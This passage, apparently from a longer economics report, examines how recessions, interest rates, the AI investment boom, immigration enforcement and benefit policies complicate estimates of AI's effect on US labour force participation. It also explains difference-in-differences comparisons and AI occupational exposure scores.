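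In recessions, unemployed people become less likely to leave the labour force, and about three-quarters of this drop in the exit rate comes from a change in who is unemployed. Recessions begin with waves of layoffs, which add many prime-age men with steady work histories to the unemployed, and these men seldom stop looking for work. Fewer people move from unemployment to nonparticipation and more move the other way, and these flows account for around a third of the rise in unemployment.

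Participation still falls because unemployed people leave the labour force far more often than people with jobs. Suppose that in good times 3% of employed people and 25% of unemployed people leave each month. In a labour force of 1,000 with 40 unemployed, about 39 people leave. If a recession then raises the number of unemployed to 100 and cuts their exit rate to 20%, 47 people leave each month, even though each unemployed person is less likely to leave.

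Hobijn and Şahin (2021), in *Maximum Employment and the Participation Cycle*, found that this participation cycle lags the unemployment cycle and is largest in the groups whose unemployment rises most. Eusepi and Sahin, in *Assessing Maximum Employment*, conclude that participation rises in good times more because people who find steady work are likely to stay in the labour force than because new people enter it.

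Layoffs caused by AI would lower participation by the same route. The flows between unemployment and nonparticipation therefore cannot show whether a recession or AI caused the original job losses. These flows are also hard to measure. Elsby and colleagues cite checks in which interviewers questioned some households a second time. About one in ten of the people found to be unemployed in the second interview had been recorded as outside the labour force in the first.

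### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

The best estimates of the delay come from comparing US states. A national slump in one industry hurts some states more than others. In *The Long-Lived Cyclicality of the Labor Force Participation Rate*, Cajner, Coglianese and Montes (2021) predicted each state's loss of output from its industry mix five years earlier and each industry's performance in all the other states. They then followed participation for ten years, removing anything that affected all states equally in a given year so that they didn't have to estimate a national trend.

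The table shows what follows a one-time loss of 1% of a state's output.

| Measure | Largest change | Years until the largest change | Years until recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | +0.4 points | 1 | 6 |
| Employment–population ratio | −0.4 points | 2 | 7 |
| Participation rate, ages 16 and over | −0.2 points | 4 | 8 |
| Participation rate, prime age | −0.14 points | 4 | 8 |

Participation reaches its lowest point three years after unemployment peaks, and it finishes recovering two years after unemployment returns to normal.

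The recession of 2007–09 left US output 8.1% below its earlier trend. Multiplying this gap by the estimates in the table gives an eventual fall of about 1.6 percentage points in overall participation and 1.1 points in the prime-age rate. Cajner and colleagues found that the predicted path was close to the age-adjusted national rate. Both fell slowly until 2014 and then recovered. *CBO's Projection of Labor Force Participation Rates* (2018) used a different method and put the largest cyclical loss at 1.2 points overall and 1.3 for prime-age people.

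People's reasons for being outside the labour force help explain the delay. At first, nearly all the additional nonparticipants say they want a job, but the number who want one returns to normal after four or five years. The number who are studying, looking after a home or family, or ill or disabled stays above normal for longer. A laid-off worker who starts a degree or takes over the care of a parent does not stop as soon as employers start hiring again.

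The cycle also affects some groups much more than others. Participation among people aged 16 to 24 falls by about half a percentage point for each 1% of lost output. Among prime-age people, those with less education leave the labour force in large numbers, while participation among the more educated doesn't change significantly. A fall in participation among prime-age graduates would therefore be harder to attribute to an ordinary recession than a fall in most other groups. This helps in looking for an effect of AI, because exposure to AI is greatest in occupations that employ highly educated people.

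Cajner and colleagues warn anyone comparing places that part of a lasting local fall in participation can come from migration. After a bad shock to a state, people aged 25 to 39 gradually move away or never move there. They participate more than most age groups, so the state's unadjusted participation rate stays low for at least ten years, even though people of any given age are as likely to participate as before.

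### Subtracting the cycle

To remove the cycle from the national rate, economists usually fit an equation to past data:

participation = trend − b₀ × gap this year − b₁ × gap last year − … − bₖ × gap k years ago + remainder

The gap is the unemployment rate minus its normal rate, which is the rate when the economy is neither in a slump nor overheating. The weights b₀ to bₖ measure how strongly participation responds to the gap in each year. The remainder is the part of participation that neither the trend nor the cycle explains, and an analyst would look there for an effect of AI.

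The number of past years of the unemployment gap that an analyst includes can determine the result. In a hypothetical economy recovering from a recession, the gap has been 4, 3, 2, 1 and now 0 points in successive years. The trend for prime-age participation is 84.0% and the actual rate is 83.4%. Four analysts agree that a one-point gap that never closed would eventually lower participation by 0.3 points, but each spreads that effect evenly over a different number of years.

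| Earlier years included | Weight on each year's gap | Effect of the cycle | Expected rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.00 | 84.00% | −0.60 |
| One | 0.150 | −0.15 | 83.85% | −0.45 |
| Three | 0.075 | −0.45 | 83.55% | −0.15 |
| Four | 0.060 | −0.60 | 83.40% | 0.00 |

An analyst who ignores the past finds an unexplained fall of 0.6 points in the participation rate, but no unexplained fall remains if the analysis goes back four years. The 0.6 points is more than the 0.3 to 0.4 points that AI might have caused if employers had turned all the time it saved into job losses.

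It is hard to tell from the data how many years to include, because unemployment falls so steadily after most recessions that each year's gap is a good guide to the next, and because the United States has had only six recessions since 1976. Several versions of the equation may fit the past about equally well but give different results for the present.

The normal unemployment rate is uncertain too. Hornstein and Kudlyak put the trend at about 5% in 2024. By that estimate, unemployment of 4.0% in November 2026 is one point below normal, and if that gap lasted, participation should end up 0.3 points above its trend. An analyst who thought 4% was normal would expect no boost. Participation's response to the cycle may also have changed. Van Zandweghe (2017), in *The Changing Cyclicality of Labor Force Participation*, found that participation became more sensitive to the cycle around 1984, so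 an equation fitted to older data would remove too little of the cycle's effect.

These choices mattered after 2007. By 2014 participation had fallen about three percentage points, and Cajner and colleagues report that estimates of how much of this decline was cyclical ranged from 20% to 60%, or from about 0.6 to 1.8 points. The gap between those estimates, about 1.2 points, is several times as large as any effect AI is likely to have had so far.

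### When automation and recessions arrive together

Even an analyst who chose the right number of years could subtract AI's effect by mistake. Suppose AI puts 1% of the labour force out of work in an otherwise healthy economy. The unemployment gap rises to one point, and if it stays there, the equation above eventually predicts a fall of 0.3 points in participation. If some of the people who lost their jobs stop looking and participation falls by 0.3 points, subtracting the predicted fall leaves zero, and the analyst would wrongly attribute the whole fall to the business cycle.

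The problem is worse if firms automate mainly during recessions, as Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu argued they do. Routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly work, largely involve following set procedures. In the United States these jobs disappear mostly in recessions, and the workers who lose them take a long time to move into other work. That would help to explain the "jobless recoveries" since 1990. Employment grew by a little over 5% in the two years after earlier recessions, but by just under 1% after the later ones.

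Job advertisements provide similar evidence. Hershbein and Kahn, in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared metropolitan areas after the 2007–09 recession. Employers in the hardest-hit areas raised their skill requirements more, and the increases lasted until at least the end of 2015. The increases accompanied higher capital investment and were largest in routine office occupations. Gaggl and Kaufmann (2019), in *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that the cyclical behaviour of both routine and non-routine jobs changed around 1990, and that the change weakened later recoveries.

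Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, doubt that technology caused the jobless recoveries in the US. If it had, other rich countries should have had them too, because they lost middle-skill jobs to the same machines and software. They examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Output recovered more slowly after 1985, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly. Industries with many routine tasks, and those more exposed to robots, did not have worse employment recoveries than before. The result for industries that used a lot of information technology was less clear, because they added jobs more slowly in the first year of recent recoveries but not in the second.

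When they looked at the United States alone, they found the pattern Jaimovich and Siu had described. They suggest something specific to the country may explain it, such as longer unemployment benefits or weaker unions. Their evidence counts against technology as a general cause of jobless recoveries, but the problem with the correction remains for US data. Routine jobs did disappear in US recessions, whatever the reason, so an equation fitted to those recessions treats the usual amount of automation as part of the cycle.

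One remedy is to measure the cycle by output instead of unemployment, as Cajner and colleagues do. A recession lowers both output and employment, whereas AI that does people's work should lower employment without lowering output. Adjusting for output would then leave AI's effect in the part of the change in participation that the cycle doesn't explain. This is only a partial remedy, because displaced workers spend less, which could reduce output and look like an ordinary slump.

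The next recession may make it harder than earlier ones did to separate the effects of AI from those of the downturn. In August 2025 Murat Tasci, an economist at the bank JPMorgan, warned that firms might use a downturn to replace scientists, designers, lawyers and other professionals whose work is not routine. *This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers* (Ma, 2025) reports that such workers make up nearly 45% of employment, up from 30% in the early 1980s, and that past recessions barely affected them. Tasci called it "ominous" that, among the unemployed, people from these professions outnumbered people from non-routine manual jobs, such as food preparation, for the first time. Some of that change reflects growth in the number of professionals. Unemployment was falling in late 2026, so the warning had not yet been tested.

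### Interest rates and ChatGPT

The effects of generative AI are hard to separate from those of the business cycle because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while interest rates were rising. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 4% by the end of the year. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand, and they especially hurt technology companies, whose value depends on profits far in the future. Those companies also employ people in many of the occupations most exposed to AI.

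A comparison of participation before and after November 2022 therefore measures the effects of both events together. Waiting for the effect of the rate rises to pass does not help much, because participation responds slowly. If the rate rises reduced output by 1% in 2023, the estimates from US states imply that their effect on prime-age participation would be largest in 2027, at 0.14 percentage points. That is modest, but it is more than the largest effect AI is likely to have had in a year. Attempts to work out how much of young workers' losses the higher rates explain rely on comparing occupations, which is not possible with the participation rate.

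### The AI boom as a cause in its own right

Investment in AI can also raise participation. Building a data centre takes electricians, construction workers and engineers, and supplying it takes people who make cooling equipment and power lines. When these workers spend their wages, they support jobs in shops and restaurants. If expansions work like recessions in reverse, AI investment that raised output by 1% would raise prime-age participation by about 0.14 percentage points after four years. If displacement lowered participation by 0.3 to 0.4 points, this increase would hide between a third and a half of the fall.

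The gains and losses would affect different people. Construction draws heavily on men without degrees, whose participation responds strongly to demand, while the displaced workers would mostly be in offices. A flat national rate could hide a rise in the first group and a fall in the second. The building work will also slow at some point. That slowdown could lower participation several years after the AI spending began, even if AI had replaced no one.

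Share prices may work in the opposite direction. Fanzeres (2026), in *Fewer Americans Are Working or Looking for a Job*, reports that economists at Bank of America linked the fall in participation to a two-year rise of more than 35% in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They argue that people with large retirement savings could afford to stop work sooner. To the extent that hopes for AI drove the rise in share prices, AI would have lowered participation by helping people retire early, without displacing anyone.

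Nobody has measured this effect, but there is some indirect support for it. Cajner and colleagues found that retirements, if anything, decline after a downturn, and one reason they suggest is that people's savings have lost value. A boom could plausibly increase retirements by raising the value of savings. But the effect on the 2026 figures was probably small. In the St. Louis Fed's breakdown of the fall in participation to June, changes in behaviour among people aged 55 and over lowered the overall rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

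Restricting the figures to prime-age people removes most early retirements, including some that might be signs of displacement. The investment firm PIMCO notes that employers have not filled many of the jobs that highly paid older workers left. If AI is why employers don't need replacements, jobs that younger people might have had are disappearing through voluntary retirements.

A fall in share prices might also lead older people to delay retirement, which would raise overall participation just as a recession began to push younger people out.

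### Falling unemployment in late 2026

The unemployment rate was 4.03% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025 and 0.27 percentage points lower than six months earlier. A recession or a wave of AI layoffs raises unemployment before it lowers participation, so the fall in participation in mid-2026 does not look like the start of either.

The fall in participation could have been the late stage of an earlier slump. Participation is normally still falling two to four years after a shock, even though unemployment has begun to improve. According to PIMCO, unemployment had peaked in late 2025, so participation would normally keep falling until about 2028. The prime-age participation rate eventually falls by roughly a third as much as the unemployment rate rises, so an unemployment peak half a percentage point above normal would lower prime-age participation by less than 0.2 points over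 several years. That cannot explain the sudden drop in June, but it could add to any slow decline that an analyst might later attribute to AI.

Unemployment can also fall for reasons that have little to do with demand for workers. Berger points out that when the labour force is barely growing, the economy needs very few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Employers added an average of only 58,000 jobs a month in the six months to November, and unemployment still fell. Axios' *Aging U.S. demographics jolt labor market data* (2026) reports that Tom Barkin, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, said in August that fewer jobs were being added but fewer people were looking for them.

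PIMCO was more pessimistic in the summer, calculating that unemployment would have been about 5.6% in July if participation had stayed at its December 2025 level. That figure counts everyone missing from the labour force as a jobseeker, including people who left because of ageing and those who appeared to be missing only because of the January population revision. If we add back only the 0.33 percentage points of participation that the St. Louis Fed attributed to changes in behaviour, unemployment comes to about 4.6%.

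PIMCO also saw a possible sign of AI in the share of people without jobs who find one in the next month. That share had dropped to 5%, from 6 or 7% just after the pandemic, with the decline concentrated among prime-age and college-educated people. An ordinary downturn would have hurt the less educated most, so this pattern deserves more attention than the fall in participation itself. But hiring could also have slowed for other reasons, including uncertainty about government policy.

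Two other pieces of evidence count against hidden weakness. In an ordinary downturn, nearly all the additional nonparticipants at first say they want a job, but Fanzeres found that such people made up only a small fraction of the increase in nonparticipants in 2026. In September, Michael Gapen, chief US economist at the bank Morgan Stanley, warned that unemployment might rise if participation recovered, because some of the people returning would be looking for work. Participation recovered by almost half a percentage point between July and October, but unemployment was 4.1% in both months, so most of those who came back must have had jobs.

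Falling unemployment does not rule out AI displacement, since the investment boom could have created jobs as fast as AI removed them. But few of the office workers who lost their jobs would be hired to build data centres, and displaced office workers tend to keep looking for work. Large-scale displacement should therefore have increased long-term unemployment. According to Berger, the number of people unemployed for 15 weeks or more hardly changed over the year to November. They became a larger share of the unemployed only because fewer people had been looking for a short time.

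## Allowing for changes in policy

Most policies have a clear starting point and apply to some people and not to others, so their effects on participation are easier to check than those of recessions or generational trends. The Economic Policy Institute expects that, apart from immigration, even quite ambitious policies would change participation only modestly compared with its past swings. But AI's effect on the prime-age rate so far is probably modest too, at no more than about a tenth of a percentage point a year, and some policies can change the rate by as much.

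### Immigrants who leave and immigrants who stop working

Immigration enforcement has tightened since January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office. Fanzeres notes that about 66% of foreign-born adults participate, compared with 61% of natives, so the overall rate falls when immigrants leave. The effect is small, because people who leave the country drop out of the population as well as the labour force. If N people with a participation rate of q leave a population of P with a participation rate of R,

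change in the rate = −N × (q − R) ÷ (P − N)

In November 2026 the overall rate was 61.8% and the adult population was about 276 million. If one million foreign-born adults left the country, the rate would fall by (66 − 61.8) ÷ 275, or 0.015 percentage points. If the same million were all in the labour force, and stayed in the country but stopped working or looking for work, the rate would fall by 1 ÷ 276, or 0.36 points.

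The table adds two other cases. The prime-age column assumes that all one million are non-citizens aged 25 to 54.

| What one million immigrants do | Overall rate | Prime-age rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the country (a typical mix of people) | −0.015 points | +0.04 points |
| Leave the country (all men) | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Leave the country (all in the labour force) | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Stay, but leave the labour force | −0.36 | −0.77 |

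When a typical mix of immigrants leaves the country, the prime-age participation rate rises slightly. The Economic Policy Institute's figures for 2024 imply that about 78% of prime-age non-citizens participated, compared with 84% of natives, because only 64% of non-citizen women participated. But immigrants have the higher rate among all adults, largely because a smaller share of them are old enough to have retired.

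Brookings' *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (2026) estimates that more people left the United States than entered it in 2025, and projects the same for 2026. Its range for 2026 is a net loss of 340,000 to 890,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *US population poised for historic decline under Trump’s immigration crackdown* (2026). In 2024, the country had a net gain of 2.2 million. Most of the change comes from a fall in arrivals. Gooding's *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans* (2026) reports that arrivals fell from about 4.7 million in 2024 to 2.6 million in 2025, while departures rose only from 2.5 million to between 2.6 and 2.8 million.

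The midpoint for 2026 is 1.6 million fewer immigrants than in a typical year, when the country gains about a million people. Even if all of them were adults, this would lower the overall participation rate by less than 0.03 points. The St. Louis Fed attributed 0.33 points of the fall in the first half of 2026 to changes in behaviour. A fall of that size would require about 20 million foreign-born adults to leave the country, or only 900,000 to stay but stop working.

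Estimates of net migration differ widely. For 2025, the San Francisco Fed's *Immigration and Changes in Labor Force Demographics* (2025) projected a gain of about half a million people, whereas the lowest Brookings estimate is a loss of 260,000. But switching from one estimate to the other changes the calculated participation rate by only about 0.01 points.

Lower immigration has a larger effect on the number of new jobs needed to keep unemployment steady. According to Gooding, that number fell from as many as 243,000 a month in early 2025 to about 25,000 in 2026, so weak hiring alone is now poor evidence that AI is displacing workers.

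### Have immigrants stopped working?

Some immigrants may stay at home because they fear a raid at work. Others lose permission to work. The National Foundation for American Policy's *US Labor Force Analysis Jan 2025 to June 2026* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court allowed the administration to end Temporary Protected Status for Haitians and Syrians. This status lets people from countries in crisis live and work legally in the United States. Those who lose it but keep working informally still count as employed, as long as someone in the household tells the interviewer about the job.

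There was little sign in 2025 that foreign-born people were leaving the labour force in large numbers. The foreign-born population aged 16 and over was about 50.4 million in March 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-7. Employment status of the civilian population by nativity and sex*. If a million of them had left the labour force, their participation rate would have fallen by about two percentage points. The rate averaged 66.5% in 2024 and was 66.3% in December 2025, according to the bureau.

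June 2026 is harder to judge. The reported fall of 740,000 in the foreign-born labour force could explain nearly all of that month's 0.6-point drop in the prime-age rate if those people were all of prime age and had stayed in the country. If they had emigrated, they would explain less than 0.1 points. Emigration on that scale in a single month is implausible, since the midpoint of the Brookings range for the whole year is a net loss of 615,000 people.

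The apparent loss of 740,000 foreign-born workers may not have happened, because errors in counts by birthplace can be that large. The population controls do not cover these counts, which can change implausibly from month to month. The National Foundation for American Policy's *Labor Force Analysis* (2026) reports that in one month the estimated US-born population fell by 664,000 while the estimated foreign-born population rose by 830,000.

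Enforcement could also change who answers the survey. The CPS has no question about legal status, but a family that fears deportation may still refuse to talk to a government interviewer, or may leave a working relative off the list of household members. Suppose the survey represents ten million people in some group, and 70% of them are in the labour force. If a tenth of those in the labour force stop responding and everyone else continues, the group's measured participation rate drops to 67.7%. Because the weights still scale the group up to ten million, the overall rate falls by 0.08 points although nobody has stopped working. The size of the real effect is unknown because the survey cannot show which missing households contain people without legal status.

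### Benefits, child care and work requirements

Other policies mostly change participation among people who stay in the population. The effect sizes in the table are rough, and some depend on assumptions given below it.

| Policy | People most affected | Direction | Approximate size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability insurance | Ages 45 to 64 | Down | Up to 0.3 points for prime-age men with only a high school diploma | Over decades |
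| Later full pension age | Ages 62 to 67 | Up | 0.08 points on the overall rate for each two-month increase | As each birth year reaches its sixties |
| Child care subsidies | Mothers of young children | Up | 0.2 to 0.3 points on the prime-age rate | Within about two years |
| Remote work | Parents and other carers | Probably up | No reliable estimate | Since 2020 |
| Work requirements | Ages 19 to 64 | Up, if at all | 0 to 0.15 points on the overall rate | Food aid from late 2025, Medicaid by January 2027 |

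**Disability insurance.** Social Security Disability Insurance replaces part of the earnings of people whose health prevents them from doing substantial work. Recipients lose the benefit if they earn too much, which gives them a reason to stay out of work. The number of workers receiving it tripled between 1980 and 2013, but the Economic Policy Institute concludes that the program explains little of the fall in men's participation. In a comparison it cites of men with only a high school diploma, disability benefits accounted for 0.3 percentage points of the decline between 1975–84 and 2008–17 at ages 45 to 54, and 0.01 points at younger prime ages. These effects are too slow to explain a fall within a single year.

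**Retirement rules.** A 1983 law is raising the age at which people can claim a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67, in steps of two months per birth year. The last step applies to people born in 1960 or later, who start to turn 67 in 2027. The economist Giovanni Mastrobuoni found that each of the earlier two-month steps delayed retirement by about a month. If 2.5 million people born in a given year are still working in their early sixties and each works an extra month, the labour force is about 210,000 people larger at any time. That raises the overall rate by 0.08 points and leaves the prime-age rate unchanged.

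**Child care and family benefits.** Child care subsidies raise participation by helping more parents afford to work. During the pandemic, the federal government gave child care providers $24 billion to stay open. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the money raised participation among mothers of children under six by two to three percentage points. These mothers are roughly a tenth of the prime-age population, so the prime-age rate would have risen by 0.2 to 0.3 points. That increase is close in size to the 0.3 to 0.4 points by which AI might have lowered the rate in the extreme case.

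**Remote work.** American workers have no legal right to ask to work from home, although by April 2024, 25 of the 38 countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich nations, had laws that let workers request remote work or flexible hours. Changes in the United States therefore depend mainly on employers, including the federal government, which ordered its staff back to the office in January 2025. If such orders push parents out of work, participation could fall among workers in the same office occupations most exposed to AI. But the Economic Policy Institute describes the evidence on remote work and participation as inconclusive, and two government surveys differ on whether mothers work remotely more than other women.

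**Work requirements.** The budget law of July 2025 tightened the rules of two programmes for people on low incomes. For food aid, it raised the upper age for the work requirement from 54 to 64 and extended the requirement to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. People who do not meet it can receive benefits for only three months in three years. For Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through its expansion must show 80 hours a month of work, training or volunteering, or study at least half-time. Parents of children aged 13 and under and people who are medically frail are among those exempt. States had until 1 January 2027 to introduce the Medicaid requirement, although the federal government could give some of them until the end of 2028.

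These rules are meant to raise participation, so they are an unlikely cause of the fall in mid-2026. People can also meet them by volunteering or studying, neither of which puts them in the labour force. About 20 million adults have Medicaid through the expansion. KFF, a health policy research group, found that only about 8% of working-age adults on Medicaid without disability benefits were out of work for reasons other than illness, caring or study. The same share of the expansion group would be 1.6 million people. If a quarter of them joined the labour force, the overall rate would rise by about 0.15 percentage points. Past experience suggests a much smaller increase.

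### Testing a policy explanation

A policy that changed participation should have changed it most among the people it applies to, and from about the time it began. Economists estimate the effect as

policy effect = change among affected people − change among similar, unaffected people

Like the comparisons of commuting zones, this comparison removes the effects of anything that affected both groups equally. It is worth checking that the two groups' participation rates moved together before the policy started.

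In June 2018, Arkansas introduced a Medicaid work requirement for people aged 30 to 49. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard compared this group with people of other ages in Arkansas and with residents of three other southern states. More people in the affected group lost their health insurance, but their employment did not change significantly. In Virginia, the work requirement for food aid stopped at age 50 at the time, so another study compared people just under and just over that age. The requirement cut the number of affected people receiving food aid by about half, again without a clear increase in employment.

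The child care estimate passes part of the test. Participation among mothers of young children rose faster than among other women while the subsidies lasted. It levelled off around the time the funds ran out in September 2023, and then followed the same path as other women's. But the estimate controls only for state unemployment and a larger child tax credit, and remote work was spreading over the same period. If remote work helped mothers of young children more than other women, some of the effect attributed to the subsidies would be due to remote work.

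Immigration enforcement is a weaker explanation for 2026. Arrivals had already collapsed in 2025, yet the prime-age rate reached its high of 84.0% in January 2026. Participation among US-born adults also fell only 0.2 points in the year to that January, from 61.4% to 61.2%, according to the National Foundation for American Policy. Morgan Stanley estimates that ageing alone lowers the overall rate by about that much each year, as Fanzeres reports.

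The National Foundation for American Policy found that the participation rate of US-born people fell from 61.8% in June 2025 to 61.0% in June 2026. Most of this fall comes from ageing and from the new population controls, which lowered the rate for all adults by about 0.4 points, so enforcement, AI and other causes can account for only a small part of it. The fall is therefore weak evidence against enforcement being the main cause of falling participation, even though enforcement does not target US-born people.

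If a policy caused the June drop, its effect must also have worn off by September. The end of protected status for Haitians does not fit, because losing a work permit has a lasting effect. Most of the recovery was also among Hispanic people, and few Haitians are Hispanic. A short burst of raids would fit better. Tara Watson, an economist who worked on the Brookings estimates, told Gooding that local surges in enforcement had led to job losses and closed small businesses. An analyst could test this explanation by comparing monthly participation rates in cities that had surges with those in similar cities that did not.

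Natives in the same city would be a poor comparison group. If a restaurant closes because its cooks have stopped coming to work, its US-born waiters lose their jobs too. Economists and campaigners disagree about whether natives gain or lose overall. The National Foundation for American Policy points out that unemployment among US-born workers rose from 4.3% to 4.7% in the year to January 2026, while the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, sees signs in the household survey that natives' employment has improved.

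### How policy can hide displacement

Policy can hold participation up and hide a fall caused by AI, so an analyst who looks for other causes only when the rate falls will miss it. If AI lowered the prime-age rate by 0.1 points in 2027 and the Medicaid rule brought 130,000 prime-age people into the labour force, the two effects would cancel and the published rate would not change. Comparing states could separate them, because the rule applies mainly in states that expanded Medicaid. If AI affected all states about equally, participation would fall in states without the rule but not in the others.

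Policy can also change how the same job loss appears in the statistics. A bookkeeper who loses a job to software and needs Medicaid might deliver groceries for 20 hours a week to meet the 80-hour-a-month work requirement. The bookkeeper still counts as employed, so the participation rate does not fall. With the same savings but no work requirement, the bookkeeper might have stopped looking for work, which would have lowered the rate.

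It is just as easy to mistake the effect of a policy change for an effect of AI. If a state cut child care subsidies in the year that its insurers adopted AI, mothers in their thirties might leave insurance jobs because they could no longer pay for a nursery. The fall in participation would be concentrated in an occupation highly exposed to AI. Comparing these mothers with women in the same jobs who have no young children would help to show which cause mattered more.

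### Benefits created in response to AI

It makes sense to subtract the effect of a policy that would have existed without AI, such as the 2025 work requirements. But if Congress creates a benefit because AI is putting people out of work, and the benefit leads some people to stop looking for work, their departure is part of AI's total effect on participation.

There is a precedent in trade policy. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs to imports. The program later paid for retraining and extended their income support, which let some of them study full-time instead of looking for work.

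Suppose AI puts one million prime-age people out of work, and 250,000 of them would leave the labour force without any new benefit. Congress then creates a similar programme, a two-year training grant, and another 300,000 stop searching for work in order to study. Participation falls by 0.42 percentage points instead of 0.19. Subtracting the grant's effect gives 0.19 points, which is how much AI would have lowered participation if the government had not responded. But this understates how much lower participation is because of AI, which is 0.42 points.

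The larger figure does not mean that workers are worse off, because some of the 300,000 may return to better jobs than they would have found by searching. Participation would then recover when their courses end. The reason for a policy is also often unclear. A government might expand early retirement partly because of AI and partly because an election is close. An analyst should then report the result with and without the policy's effect.

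### Unemployed in one country, inactive in another

Existing institutions also help determine whether displaced workers stay in the labour force. The geographers Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill found that when Britain's coal mines closed in the 1980s and early 1990s, little of the job loss appeared as higher recorded unemployment. The main change was that men left the labour force (British statistics call this "economic inactivity"), many of them for sickness benefits. Those benefits paid more than unemployment benefit and did not require claimants to look for work, so a former miner with a bad back had good reason to claim them. If local jobs had been plentiful, many of these men would probably have been working despite their health.

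The British system still treats the two groups differently. In early 2026, a single adult on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, could receive roughly twice as much if an assessor found them too ill to prepare for work. They also did not have to look for a job. In April 2026 the government halved the extra payment for most new claimants. An office worker with depression who lost a job to AI in March might therefore have stopped looking for work and become inactive, while one who lost the same job in May had more reason to keep looking and count as unemployed. The participation rate would then fall only in the first case, even though both workers lost their jobs to AI.

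The number of working-age people in Britain who were inactive because of long-term sickness rose from about 2.1 million just before the pandemic to about 2.8 million in 2024. Much of that increase came before ChatGPT was released, so AI cannot have started it. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because the response rate for the British labour force survey fell below 20% in 2023.

Germany, by contrast, used public money in the recession of 2008–09 to help firms cut hours instead of jobs, and people on shorter hours still counted as employed. The Economic Policy Institute notes that German unemployment edged down while the US rate more than doubled. Participation also held up better in most rich countries than in the United States. Between 2008 and 2014, the rate for prime-age men fell from 90.5% to 88.2% in the United States, but only from 92.3% to 91.8% across the OECD.

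If AI cut demand for office work by the same amount everywhere, an American office worker might become unemployed, a British one might leave the labour force, and a German one might stay employed but work fewer hours. A larger fall in participation in one country would therefore be weak evidence that AI had displaced more people there, unless the countries compared had similar benefit rules and support for shorter hours.

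## Comparing workers by their exposure to AI

Ageing, recessions and policy changes affect people in many kinds of work, but generative AI should mainly affect those whose tasks it can do. Economists therefore compare workers in more and less exposed occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most of these comparisons find no clear effect on exposed workers as a whole, but several find that exposed occupations are employing fewer young people. Very few of the comparisons measure participation, because people outside the labour force have no current occupation.

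### The calculation and its assumptions

The method, difference-in-differences, is the same one that economists use to test the effects of policies:

effect = (exposed group after − exposed group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose that 4% of people working in exposed occupations in 2021 were outside the labour force a year later, and that this share rose to 5% for those working in 2024. In less exposed occupations, the share rose from 7% to 7.5%. The increase was one percentage point for exposed workers and half a point for less exposed workers, so the estimated effect of AI is half a point. If we compared the two groups only in 2024, exposure would seem to protect people, because exposed workers leave less often. Using only the change among exposed workers would double the estimate to one point.

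The half-point difference measures AI's effect only if exits would have risen equally in both groups without AI, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. The pandemic makes it difficult to check whether exits in the two groups followed the same trend before AI. Many in-person jobs disappeared in 2020 and came back later, while office work held up, so the answer can depend on whether the baseline is 2019, 2021 or 2022.

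The comparison group must also be unaffected by AI. Suppose each group starts with 100 workers, and five people who lose exposed jobs take less exposed ones. The groups now have 95 and 105 workers, so the calculation shows a ten-point loss although everyone is still employed. If displaced workers spend less and both groups lose jobs equally as a result, the calculation misses those losses, just as comparisons of local areas miss losses that all areas share.

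### How researchers score exposure

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. In a widely used measure by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. If four of an occupation's ten tasks score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, its exposure is 0.6. People rated the tasks for one version of the measure, and the AI model GPT-4 rated them for another.

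This score covers what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined it with records of how people use Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic, to create a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if it appears often enough in work-related use. It gets full weight if Claude does the task and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. By Eloundou's score, AI could do 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, but their observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers score 75% on the new measure and data entry keyers 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, score zero. The measure misses tasks that people do with other companies' models, unless people also do them with Claude.

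Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built another score by surveying about 2,000 online gig workers on how various uses of AI relate to the abilities that jobs require. Michael Webb based his on how much the wording of AI patents overlaps with that of job descriptions. A high score on most of these measures could mean that AI replaces workers or that it makes them more productive.

Exposed workers also differ from others in pay and education. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those whose exposure score was zero, just before ChatGPT's release. The exposed group earned 47% more, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the other group. Anything else that reduced demand for highly educated workers after 2022 could therefore look like an effect of AI.

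### Why participation is hard to compare

Analysts cannot calculate a participation rate for accountants, because everyone whose current occupation is accountancy has a job. The CPS records unemployed people under their most recent occupation, unless they have never worked. But someone who left accountancy five years ago to care for a parent has no current occupation, so analysts cannot place that person in the exposed or unexposed group.

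Recording unemployed people under their last occupation also hides some of the people AI might affect first. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Dallas Fed article by Atkinson and Yamco, gives the example of a computer science graduate who, because of AI, never finds a programming job. If the graduate's last job was in a café, the survey counts them as an unemployed café worker, which raises unemployment in an occupation with little exposure to AI.

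One solution is to record people's exposure while they are working and then follow them. The CPS allows this because its households are interviewed again a year later. A researcher can check whether someone who was an accountant in March 2024 was still in the labour force in March 2025.

### Do exposed workers leave the labour force?

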